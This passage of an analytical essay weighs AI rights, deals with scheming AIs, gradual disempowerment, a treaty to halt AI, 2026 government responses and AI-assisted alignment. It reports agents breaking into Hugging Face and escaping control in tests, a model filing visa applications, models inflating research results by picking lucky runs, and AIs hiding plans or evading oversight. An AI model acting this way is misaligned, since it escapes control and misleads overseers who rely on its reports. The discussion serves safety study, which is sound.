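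They still think rights are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, because without rights a moderate AI will almost certainly attack anyway, so rights can at worst delay the war. But that near-certainty comes from the payoffs they chose. Carlsmith's model of takeover includes AIs that would stay peaceful without new rights because an attack is risky and they are fairly content. If only 20% of moderate AIs would attack without rights, and people would win half of those wars, people would lose 10% of the time. Rights would then leave people worse off if, in 15% of cases, they led to a later war against an AI too strong to beat.

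### Agreements that leave people out

AIs might keep applying the law among themselves but stop applying it to people. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs with property would have a reason not to. Any AI that helped rob humans would show other AIs that the powerful may rob the less powerful, and it could be robbed next.

If people own 5% of all wealth and the AIs seize it, dividing it in proportion to what they already have, each AI becomes about 5.3% richer. If the theft also adds a 5% chance that the AI will later lose everything, that risk cancels the gain. If people's share shrinks to 0.1%, an added risk of 0.1% is enough to deter an AI that cares only about its expected wealth. Hanson's pensioners might therefore become safer as their share of wealth shrank.

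This works only if robbing people makes an AI less secure. Assadi names three arrangements that could replace the present system: property rights for a single superintelligence, for agents with a superhuman ability to coordinate, or for AIs alone. A single superintelligence would have no other agents to alarm. Under the other two arrangements, AIs might see themselves as clearly separate from people and conclude that theft from people was no sign that AIs would be robbed too.

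Property law has sometimes protected one group while clearly excluding another. In a 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, Assadi and the host, Daniel Filan, discuss the British settlers in Tasmania. The settlers had property law, but they still took the land of the Aboriginal Tasmanians, most of whom died within a few decades. Taking that land did not make the settlers' own titles noticeably less secure.

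AIs would find it harder to draw a line that excludes people if they differed widely in ability, because the weaker AIs would have to wonder whether the strongest would later exclude them too. Drawing that line would be easier if AIs could inspect one another's code and make binding agreements. A commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* wants laws that prevent any group from concentrating power, and hopes that many competing AIs would hold one another in check, as rival human elites sometimes have. Such laws would have to be in place before the strongest AIs were powerful enough to ignore them.

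### Whether an AI would believe the offer

People could also offer individual deals before giving AIs any general rights. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that secretly have their own goals but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. Such an AI could admit to these goals and help people guard against later, more dangerous AIs. In return, people would promise it a share of the future.

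The main difficulty is that the AI can't be sure people will keep their word. Suppose it has a 10% chance of a successful takeover, which it values at 1, and gets nothing if it fails. If it trusted people completely, it would accept any offer worth more than 0.1. If it thinks the chance they'll keep their word is only 25%, the offer has to be worth more than 0.4. If it thinks the chance is 5%, even an offer worth as much as a successful takeover isn't enough.

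How much people would have to give up depends on the AI's preferences. If its satisfaction is proportional to its resources, an offer worth 0.4 to it means giving it 40% of everything. But a commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* points out that AIs with modest wishes would need very little to be satisfied, and that failing to make them a believable offer would be a great waste.

An AI has good reasons to doubt offers from people. As Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains, people have so much control over what an AI sees and remembers that it has little to check a promise against. It can't easily tell a real offer from a test, and developers often do invent situations to test AIs.

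*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests avoiding long-term promises in favor of deals that people can complete soon, in a way the AI can verify. For example, people could give the AI computing time this week instead of promising it a galaxy in a thousand years. Such an offer is more believable, but it may not be enough for an AI whose goals lie far in the future.

Each side has to trust the other. People can't see whether an AI is telling the whole truth, and it might accept payment while hiding its most dangerous plans. They could reduce this risk by paying only for things they can check, such as evidence of a weakness in their security. It would be much harder to judge whether an AI had earned a payment for loyalty.

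Giving AIs rights or payments may do little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that an aligned AI could give its income to the people it is aligned with. Assadi adds that companies would then have a stronger commercial reason to solve alignment, because only aligned AIs would choose to hand over their earnings. But a misaligned AI could also give its money away to look aligned.

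### Losing influence without a rebellion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if every AI obeyed the law and kept its promises. In its account, even slow progress in AI could cause an existential catastrophe by gradually eroding human influence over the economy, the state and culture. The argument doesn't assume hostile AIs or any single breakthrough, because ordinary incentives would be enough to cause this.

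Institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AIs do the work, pay most of the taxes and fight the wars, a government can ignore its citizens and still function. Competition can lead to this without anyone deciding to abandon people. A company that keeps its human workers loses business to one that replaces them with AIs, and a country that puts its citizens' comfort first may fall behind its rivals.

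Suppose people own 90% of the economy and AIs own 10%. If people's wealth grows by 3% a year and the AIs' by 30%, people are about 80% richer after twenty years, but their share has fallen to about 8%. That may be the comfortable retirement Hanson describes. But AIs would also buy land and energy. If these became ten times as expensive, then even without any theft, people could buy less than a fifth as much of them as before.

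*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which AIs displace people from paid work until those people can't afford to meet their basic needs. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that the process might not stop at poverty. They question why competition for resources, if strong enough to push people down to bare subsistence, wouldn't push them below it.

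*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. It points out that such accounts assume AI progresses without interruption while people steadily lose power. People might react before the process was complete, for example by voting to tax AIs or to keep certain jobs for humans. But they would have to do so while their votes still counted, and perhaps no single step would alarm them enough to act.

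This argument is a problem for Salib and Goldstein, because trade protects people in their model only while AIs gain from it. They note that foreign companies can't vote, yet governments seldom tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because the governments would lose the benefits of dealing with them. In an economy run mostly by AIs, people could be in the same position as those companies, except that nobody would lose much by taxing people to ruin.

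Alignment wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Each AI might faithfully serve the company or ministry that owns it, while those institutions gradually stopped serving the public. To stay safe, people would need to keep enough political power to decide who pays taxes and who may buy land, even when hardly anyone needed their work.

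## Political decisions to stop or slow AI development

People still have political power and could use it to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Humanity would then survive without hitting any alignment target, because there would be no superintelligence to align.

A ban would remove only the first of the five premises, that someone will build a superintelligence unless governments step in. The other four could still be true, and Yudkowsky and Soares call for a halt because they think they are. The alignment target could therefore still be narrow, and people would need to hit it if somebody built the system.

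The width of the target still affects how valuable a halt would be. Someone who thinks a superintelligence has a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe gives up little by not building one, while someone who puts the chance at 5% has to weigh that risk against the benefits a safe superintelligence might bring people.

### The halt MIRI wants

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international authority to monitor every cluster of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. They would also ban publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques, and would have states enforce these rules by bombing data centres as a last resort. In its review of their book, Transformer criticises them for describing the policy in the most shocking way possible, since the threat of force stands behind every international agreement.

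They don't want to wait for an accident to persuade people, because there may be no clear warning before the first superintelligence. Their book compares AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, but the top rung kills everybody, and no climber knows which rung that is.

The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* as an illustration. MIRI's technical governance team worked out a fuller version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later. It would limit AI training by the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. Anyone could train freely below 10²² operations, developers would need approval and inspectors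 would watch the run between 10²² and 10²⁴, and nobody could train above 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit would rule out training a model like it again. People could keep using existing models.

Inspectors can't count operations from a distance, so they would track chips. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) into a monitored facility. If each H100 does about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations and four years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rules quite easily, but would take years to break the ban.

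These limits would soon fail if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the same work would take 1/81 of the computing power after four years, so about a fifth of one H100 could do what 16 do now. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor people's PCs, which may be impossible and which Scher and colleagues consider wrong in any case.

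They would therefore also ban research that makes general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. They dislike restricting research, but see no other way to make a long halt work. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers.

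A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, and the others could use that time to make sure it kept no means of building a superintelligence. If a country or group tried to build one anyway, the signatories could impose sanctions and, if all else failed, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on its facilities.

### What a ban requires

Cappelen and colleagues call a lasting ban a "cultural plateau". They want it to protect humanity for thousands of years, so it would have to be stable, with no party tempted to abandon it. The mildest version would allow current systems and forbid more powerful ones, but the line between them would be unclear. A stricter version would ban machine learning, and the strictest would outlaw programming languages.

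Cappelen and colleagues name three conditions for a ban. Decision-makers must be convinced that AI is extremely dangerous, judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, and be able to coordinate with their rivals. Each condition is hard to meet. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in a 2024 interview that companies can defer to the state in wartime, but "right now, we don't have an emergency". AI also promises large profits, and the longer an economy relies on it, the harder it becomes to give up. Even developers who agree about the danger may keep racing, because the winner keeps most of the reward while everyone shares the risk.

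In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online material, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no country that understood the threat would want to rush ahead, because a superintelligence would kill that country's people too. They note that even North Korea, which defied international law to build nuclear weapons, has not used them.

Whether a halt works depends on how dangerous each country thinks AI is. Suppose a country values the world as it is at 100, a world in which it alone has a safe superintelligence at 150, and a catastrophe at zero. If its rivals have halted and it thinks building a superintelligence has a probability r of causing a catastrophe, cheating is worth 150 × (1 − r). That is less than 100 only if r is above one third. Cheating would be worth 15 to a leader who believed MIRI's 90%, and 135 to one who believed 10%.

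Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt to AI development. That risk may well be enough for countries collectively to prefer a halt, but each country would still be tempted to cheat, so a treaty would depend on inspectors as well as fear of extinction.

### Three routes to a ban

Cappelen and colleagues describe three ways people might come to agree on a ban, one of which is careful reflection. After a long public debate, the major governments might conclude that developing extremely powerful AI is unethical, much as people came to reject slavery. Or they might ban it out of self-interest, because it could upset an order that favours them.

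People may lack the wisdom to stop AI development on their own, but future AIs might also persuade them to stop, perhaps because the AIs don't want to build improved versions of themselves. The AIs would have to be very persuasive, and people would have to trust them about a decision in which the AIs had a large stake.

The last route is accidents. A bad enough accident could convince people that AI is dangerous, and it could also help rivals coordinate by giving them something specific to ban, such as the ability that caused it. Cappelen and colleagues think three features make an accident more likely to lead to a ban:

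- It is large.
- AI clearly caused it.
- Developers could not easily have avoided it by adjusting the system.

Larger accidents are more likely to lead to a ban but less likely to happen. Suppose that over some period a small accident has a 90% chance of happening and a 2% chance of leading to a ban if it does. A serious accident has a 30% chance of happening and a 30% chance of leading to a ban, and an enormous one has a 2% chance of happening and an 80% chance of leading to a ban. The small and enormous accidents then each add less than two percentage points to the chance of a ban, while the serious one adds nine. So if an accident does lead to a ban, it will probably be one that frightens governments without crippling them.

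A near-accident might be enough if people could see how close it came. Cappelen and colleagues also mention that supporters of a ban might fake one. If anybody found out, though, people would be slower to believe the next real accident.

### Airships and nuclear power

Cappelen and colleagues give possible examples of accidents stopping or slowing a technology. Airship development ended after the Hindenburg burned in 1937, and accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima made it much harder to build nuclear reactors. They find it remarkable that the United States has built no nuclear plant from scratch since Three Mile Island, where nobody was injured.

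The nuclear example is weaker than it sounds. The claim holds at best for new sites, since an existing plant in Georgia added two reactors in 2023 and 2024. Rising costs had also led American utilities to start cancelling reactors before the 1979 accident. France built most of its reactors after 1979, so the accident did not stop the technology elsewhere.

In both cases people also had substitutes. Airlines had aeroplanes, and power companies had coal and gas. Cappelen and colleagues give two counterexamples. People have not banned cars, though car accidents kill more than a million people a year, or most of what pollutes the air, though air pollution kills even more. AI seems closer to cars than to airships, because the companies and governments that want it have no good substitute. Cappelen and colleagues also point out that none of their successful cases has shaped a technology for a thousand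 years.

Preventing small accidents could make a ban less likely if accidents are what would persuade people to support one. Cappelen and colleagues therefore suggest that people concerned about AI should put more effort into using accidents to win support for a ban.

### Job losses instead of accidents

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that this would work. If an AI killed a few people, the companies that profit from it could blame a technical glitch and promise to fix it. If an accident nearly ended humanity, it might be too late to stop the technology. And the most dangerous AIs might give no warning, behaving well until they were strong enough to win. Sterri and Skjelbred also think it may be wrong to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come.

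They would rely on job losses. Mass unemployment is hard to dismiss as a glitch, and it would draw in trade unions and small businesses that take little interest in AI safety. It would have to happen fast, because if AI replaced workers gradually, many would find other jobs, governments could calm the rest with small concessions, and people might blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that supporters of a ban might, for a time, favour faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income. They admit that this is ethically dubious, that unemployment could lead to authoritarian governments or war, and that the strategy might fail if the public found out about it.

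Cappelen and colleagues reply that they proposed working hard for a ban after an accident happens, not causing one. They know of no case in which fear of labour unrest led to a permanent ban on automating an entire field. The Luddites failed to keep machines out of the English textile industry. Their best counterexample is New Jersey, where an old law partly inspired by worries about automation still bars drivers from pumping their own petrol.

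They also point out that angry workers in the United States have little influence on Chinese policy, and that a country that refuses to ban AI can expect to grow faster than countries that ban it. Finally, fast automation makes an economy depend on AI sooner, so a ban might be harder to carry out by the time workers are angry enough to demand one.

The two triggers might also lead to different laws. Someone who has lost a job to AI wants companies to stop using it for that job, and a ban on its use would be enough. Under such a ban, companies could still develop more powerful systems in private. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that a ban on use would be dangerous for this reason, but a workers' movement seems more likely to demand one than a ban on research. Another worry is that AIs may become dangerous before they take many jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors won't pay for ever more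 capable models unless companies sell products along the way, which is plausible as long as investors want early returns.

### How governments responded in 2026

The Hugging Face break-in is a good test of the accident route. AI clearly caused it, as OpenAI acknowledged on July 21. But it was small. Hugging Face said the agents reached five customer datasets, and nobody was hurt. It also looked fixable. OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring, all of which would let it keep developing its models.

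California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on November 16. As Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the company's practices are a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that interferes with rights the public shares. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but publicly disclosed only 27.

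Besides inspection, the suit could lead a judge to order OpenAI to stop the practices Bonta objects to, which might include some kinds of training or testing. But Bonta's complaint is that OpenAI developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so the company could presumably continue once it added them. The order would also bind only OpenAI. The fines are small, at $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fines would total $400,000. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could be far larger than the fines.

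Some of the legal pressure on OpenAI predates the break-in. Florida sued the company on June 1 over the harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to its users, including children, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. In June, President Trump signed an order that lets companies give security agencies early access to their most capable hacking models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch.

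On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the signing, the vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

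The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now accepted. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

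Under the accord, an auditor who found a dangerous system could warn the board, but only the company could decide to stop it. None of these commitments limits the size of training runs or who may own chips. The accord came about two months after the break-in, but the timing doesn't show that the break-in caused it. The June order shows that the White House was already making voluntary arrangements with AI companies.

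There is better evidence for what caused the next government action. In October, a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident spurred the first action by the White House's new AI task force. That month, the task force also told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

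| Measure in 2026 | Could it stop a dangerous system? | Did an AI incident cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's suit, June | Its subject is harm to ChatGPT's users | Not the July break-in, which came later |
| Federal review, June | No, it is voluntary | Not the July break-in, which came later |
| White House accord, September | No, unless the company itself decides to | Possibly |
| Task force's first action, October | No sign that it could | Yes, the visa applications |
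| California's suit, November | Perhaps, at one company | Yes, the Hugging Face break-in |

This is roughly what Cappelen and colleagues' three features would predict. Officials responded because the incidents were clearly the work of AI, but they asked for better safeguards and more information instead of a ban because the incidents were small and seemed fixable. Even the California suit, the toughest of these measures, treats the break-in mainly as a company's failure. It includes one argument that the problem has no easy fix, in which Bonta cites OpenAI's own finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

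MIRI imagines governments reaching its proposed treaty in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI against each other's critical infrastructure, and each would begin to track chips and research at home. Later they would warn each other of large training runs, then test ways of verifying limits, and only then sign a binding agreement. A crisis or near miss could speed this up. Reports and audits might begin to provide the information this process needs. But the American measures involve no other government, and a single country can't meet the condition of coordination with rivals on its own.

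### Leaks, collapse and what a ban leaves behind

Even a real ban might not last or cover everyone. How much that matters depends on how people use the delay. Suppose that a superintelligence built today would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each decade of safety research would halve that risk.

If only some countries stop, the others soon catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. In the example, a six-month delay lowers the risk only from 50% to 48%, and a two-year delay lowers it to about 44%. A partial ban therefore does little to reduce the risk unless it leads to a global one.

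Scher and colleagues think that the United States and China together could persuade or pressure nearly every other country. It helps that AI chips, unlike software, depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

A global ban might also collapse. If it has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has less than a 1% chance of lasting a century, let alone the thousands of years that Cappelen and colleagues want. But a temporary ban can still help a great deal. If someone builds a superintelligence as soon as the ban collapses, the average risk in the example falls from 50% to about 21% with a 5% yearly chance of collapse, and to about 37% with a 20% chance. Sterri and Skjelbred also count temporary bans among the measures that could help, because they give researchers more time to work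 on alignment and control.

The chips still exist when a ban ends, so a country that left the agreement might be able to build a superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would make this much slower, since rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against destroying them, partly because governments would be less likely to agree and people would lose the AI they already use.

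A halt would also leave already trained models in existence. Scher and colleagues stress that a halt has to begin before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, inspectors would have to control how people use chips as well as how they train models, which would be much more intrusive. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their proposed agreement would be enough if governments adopted it then, but that further progress could weaken it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came after that assessment, and a ban on training would not delete them.

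The treaty would also give governments new powers over researchers and computers, and some governments could abuse them. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. Either outcome could threaten people's freedom, and so their survival in the full sense.

The case for a temporary halt depends most on whether alignment research would make progress during it. If the research made none, the risk in the example would still be 50% when the ban ended, and people would have gained only the extra years. Sterri and Skjelbred fear that a ban driven by anger over jobs might stigmatise alignment research, or even forbid it, because such research could lead back to the systems that replace workers. Scher and colleagues would lift the halt only after researchers had solved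 alignment problems for years and experts agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. This standard is sensible, but researchers would have to meet it without testing a superintelligence, the same difficulty that makes MIRI doubt there will be a second try.

How long the halt must last therefore depends on how narrow the target is. If rough obedience is enough, a few years of careful work on existing models might make the next step reasonably safe, but if an AI's values or obedience must be almost exact, the halt might have to last for decades. Governments would then have to keep enforcing it while AI caused few new accidents, and voters might forget why they had agreed to it.

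## Using early aligned AIs to align their successors

How long a halt would have to last depends on how fast alignment research goes, and AIs could do much of that research. Some researchers therefore want to make one generation of modestly capable AIs trustworthy and have it align a slightly more capable generation, which would align the next, and so on up to superintelligence. That way, no human or AI would have to align a mind far more capable than their own.

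In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith argues that developers should put the labour of their best AIs into safety in particular, such as alignment research and judging how dangerous a new system is. He describes two competing feedback loops. Better AIs speed up both the research that makes AIs more capable and the research that makes them safe. In his next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he worries that people may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, and that AIs may sabotage the research.

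### What the first AIs must be able to do

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a demanding version of the plan and a modest one. In the demanding version, developers build AIs that resemble the most competent and trustworthy people alive, and can trust them with any amount of power. The post calls this standard the "god emperor test", which an AI passes if it would keep democratic institutions in charge even after someone made it absolute ruler. Most people would fail. The post's author had a kind and apparently ethical friend at college who said that, given the chance, he would kill everyone and replace them with matter designed to feel as much pleasure as possible.

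Ten thousand AIs that passed, working at ten times human speed, could do 25,000 years of research in three months. But each would experience only two and a half years in that time. According to the post, this could be a problem if alignment needs a long series of ideas, each building on the last.

The modest version requires much less of the first AIs, which need only follow instructions reliably on hard machine-learning projects that would take a human expert about 12 months. Developers ask them to build an AI that people can trust with 24-month projects. That AI then builds one that people can also trust with other kinds of work, such as diplomacy. Ten doublings would lead from one-year projects to thousand-year ones, and the last AIs in the chain might pass the god emperor test even though the first would fail it. The post calls this a "basin of instruction following", which is close to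 Christiano's idea that a roughly obedient AI helps people make it more obedient.

The target for the first generation is wider than the target for a superintelligence because these AIs have to behave well only on work similar to what developers trained and checked them on. How they would behave in command of an army doesn't matter if nobody gives them one. They could still try to gain power through the successors they build, but only by disobeying instructions on a familiar kind of task.

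Yudkowsky and Soares reject this approach in their book, arguing that a human-level AI couldn't solve the alignment problem and, if honest, would admit it. An AI that could solve it would be "too smart, too dangerous", and developers would need to have aligned it already. The post counters that thousands of one-year researchers could together outdo any genius, and raises the question of whether a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over.

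The attack on Hugging Face makes the answer to that question less obvious for AIs than for human researchers. The agents in that attack started with separate tasks, and some joined in because others already had. Developers would have to test how large groups of AIs behave, as well as how each AI behaves on its own project.

AIs are also some way from doing year-long projects. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is a little over six doublings away, so at that rate models would reach it in just under two years. But these tasks have answers that a computer can check, and an AI that fails half the time is hardly ready to align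 its successor.

### How much alignment survives the chain

If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on its alignment, the chance that the latest generation is still aligned after ten handovers is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%. If the failure rate instead starts at 5% and halves with each handover, the chance never falls below about 90%, however many generations follow, because the later risks add almost nothing.

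| Chance of failure at each handover | Still aligned after 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| Starts at 5%, then halves each time | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Starts at 5%, then doubles each time | 8% | 0% | 0% |

All three chains begin with the same generation of AIs and the same 5% risk, so people who agree about how well developers could align the first generation could still disagree completely about the plan.

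*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives reasons to expect that the failure rate won't rise. Each generation has to align only a slightly more capable one, and more capable AIs put more work into checking. They may invent better tools for looking inside their successors, perhaps more easily than people could, because they and their successors might think in similar ways. The rate would rise only if the difficulty of checking each new generation grew faster than the checkers improved. That could happen if the AIs became able to hide their faults or started to work on problems unlike any they had trained on.

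Checking can also reduce the risk, even if the failure rate per handover never falls. If people or other AIs catch four out of five failures and redo those handovers, a 5% failure rate becomes about 1%, and the chance that ten handovers in a row succeed is about 90%. This works only if the checkers don't have the fault they are looking for, and a copy of the same model may well have it.

The calculation also assumes that the outcome of each handover is independent of the others. If every generation used the same training method, which either always worked or never did, and developers were 95% confident that it worked, the chance of success after ten handovers would still be 95%. No developer has yet completed a series of handovers like this, so any figure for the failure rate is a guess.

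### Checking research that people cannot follow

A commenter on the post thinks the plan is circular, because training depends on grading, and graders can't reward aligned behaviour unless they already know what it looks like. The commenter recalls an early experiment in which human raters trained a simulated hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover where it only looked as if it was holding the ball. Similarly, an AI might learn to write convincing but unsound arguments for an alignment method.

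Another commenter asks how anyone would judge whether a change made by an AI had improved its successor or helped it avoid oversight. The post's author replies that if superintelligences were building structures around the Sun in 2035, people wouldn't be able to check that work either, but slightly weaker superintelligences could. Their checks are reliable only if they are aligned, which depends on whether the AIs that trained them were, and so on back to an AI that people can check themselves.

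This reply works if the first AIs are aligned and each generation successfully aligns the next, so it still depends on the failure rate. The earliest steps matter most, because people can still judge the research at that stage.

Some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest. *LLMs for Alignment Research* notes that language models may write junk code, but a programmer can keep pointing out the faults until the program works. There is no such test for an argument about what a future AI will want. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments, working out what alignment should mean and how to measure it, and making a particular system more aligned. An AI with a subtle flaw could do very different amounts of damage in each.

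AIs already do well on problems with a clear score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten common faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's rules. For each fault, the AI searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and tried to improve the model's scores on safety tests. Its best methods greatly reduced all ten faults, and also worked on a test it had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. Giving the AI the humans' ideas to start from didn't improve its results.

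This is real alignment research, and AIs can do it quickly and in bulk. But developers had already named all ten faults and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues chose such faults partly because they are comparatively safe to automate. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument that an automated researcher can be dangerous on work where human judges miss its mistakes. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) also warns that measuring whether alignment research has succeeded, as opposed to measuring a common failure, is enormously hard. The faults that matter most for the hand-over plan may not have tests.

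The post suggests ways for weaker AIs to check stronger ones. Many 12-month agents could work together to grade one 24-month agent. They could also collect forecasting questions from history, hide the answers, and train the stronger AI on the questions. The weaker AIs would know the right answers even though they couldn't have worked them out.

Forecasting can be tested against past events whose outcomes are known, but no past event shows whether a new AI will stay obedient once it is much more powerful. Developers could plant faults in a model and see whether the checkers find them, but this would only test for the kinds of fault the developers had thought of.

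Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, expects human checking of AIs to weaken. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that people now manage AIs somewhat as they would manage employees. Once AIs do all the research, he expected people to be more like the board of a company staffed only by AIs, dependent on the AIs' own explanations of what was happening. He puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

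### Researchers that overstate their results

Depending on the AIs' own explanations would be a serious weakness today. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to come up with an idea, write the code, run the experiments and describe the results.

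Neither model's method came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown and for gains that didn't come from the method itself, the figure was 15%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and used the luckiest results, which can make a useless method seem to work. Their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate their scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats, and Claude Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Both write-ups described old ideas as if they were largely new.

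The newer GPT-6 Astra scored higher, but its training data probably included the human paper, and the model based its method on that paper without acknowledging it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, though it notes that agents now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify.

Being weak at research does not in itself make an AI dangerous, and Owen and Bye stress that models are improving exceptionally fast. The AIs' misleading reports are a bigger problem for the plan, because an AI that exaggerates how well a training method works could just as easily exaggerate how safe its successor is, even if it isn't trying to take over.

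If people have to check everything, they also limit how fast safety research can go. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of them spent on checking. If AIs do the other 80 days of work ten times as fast but people still do the checking, the project takes 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. A capability project that can be scored automatically might get the full tenfold speed-up. So safety research could fall behind even if AIs were equally good at both kinds of research.

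### Flaws that pass from one generation to the next

An AI could deliberately plant its own goals in its successors. According to the post, this would mean disobeying on a task close to its training, so an AI whose obedience carries over reasonably well shouldn't do it. That argument doesn't cover a flaw the AI can't see. An AI that is slightly too ready to count an unclear result as a success would grade its successor by the same standard, so it might follow its instructions as it understood them and still produce a successor with the same habit or a worse one.

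There is a little evidence that models would choose good values for themselves. In *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?* (Naam, 2026), several models edited the documents that set out their guiding principles, and every one added rules about honesty and protecting people. They also gave more weight to the wellbeing of users and society than to the company that made them. This counts against the idea that models would throw out human values at the first opportunity. But writing a rule about honesty is much easier than following it, and the models in Epoch AI's test presumably could have written one too.

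It would help if developers could see a flaw by looking inside a model, which Anthropic's interpretability team tries to do. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking the network into parts that people can interpret, but now works mainly on research that could help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

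Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. These tools can help explain why a model misbehaved and can catch some problems that never appear in its written output. But the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

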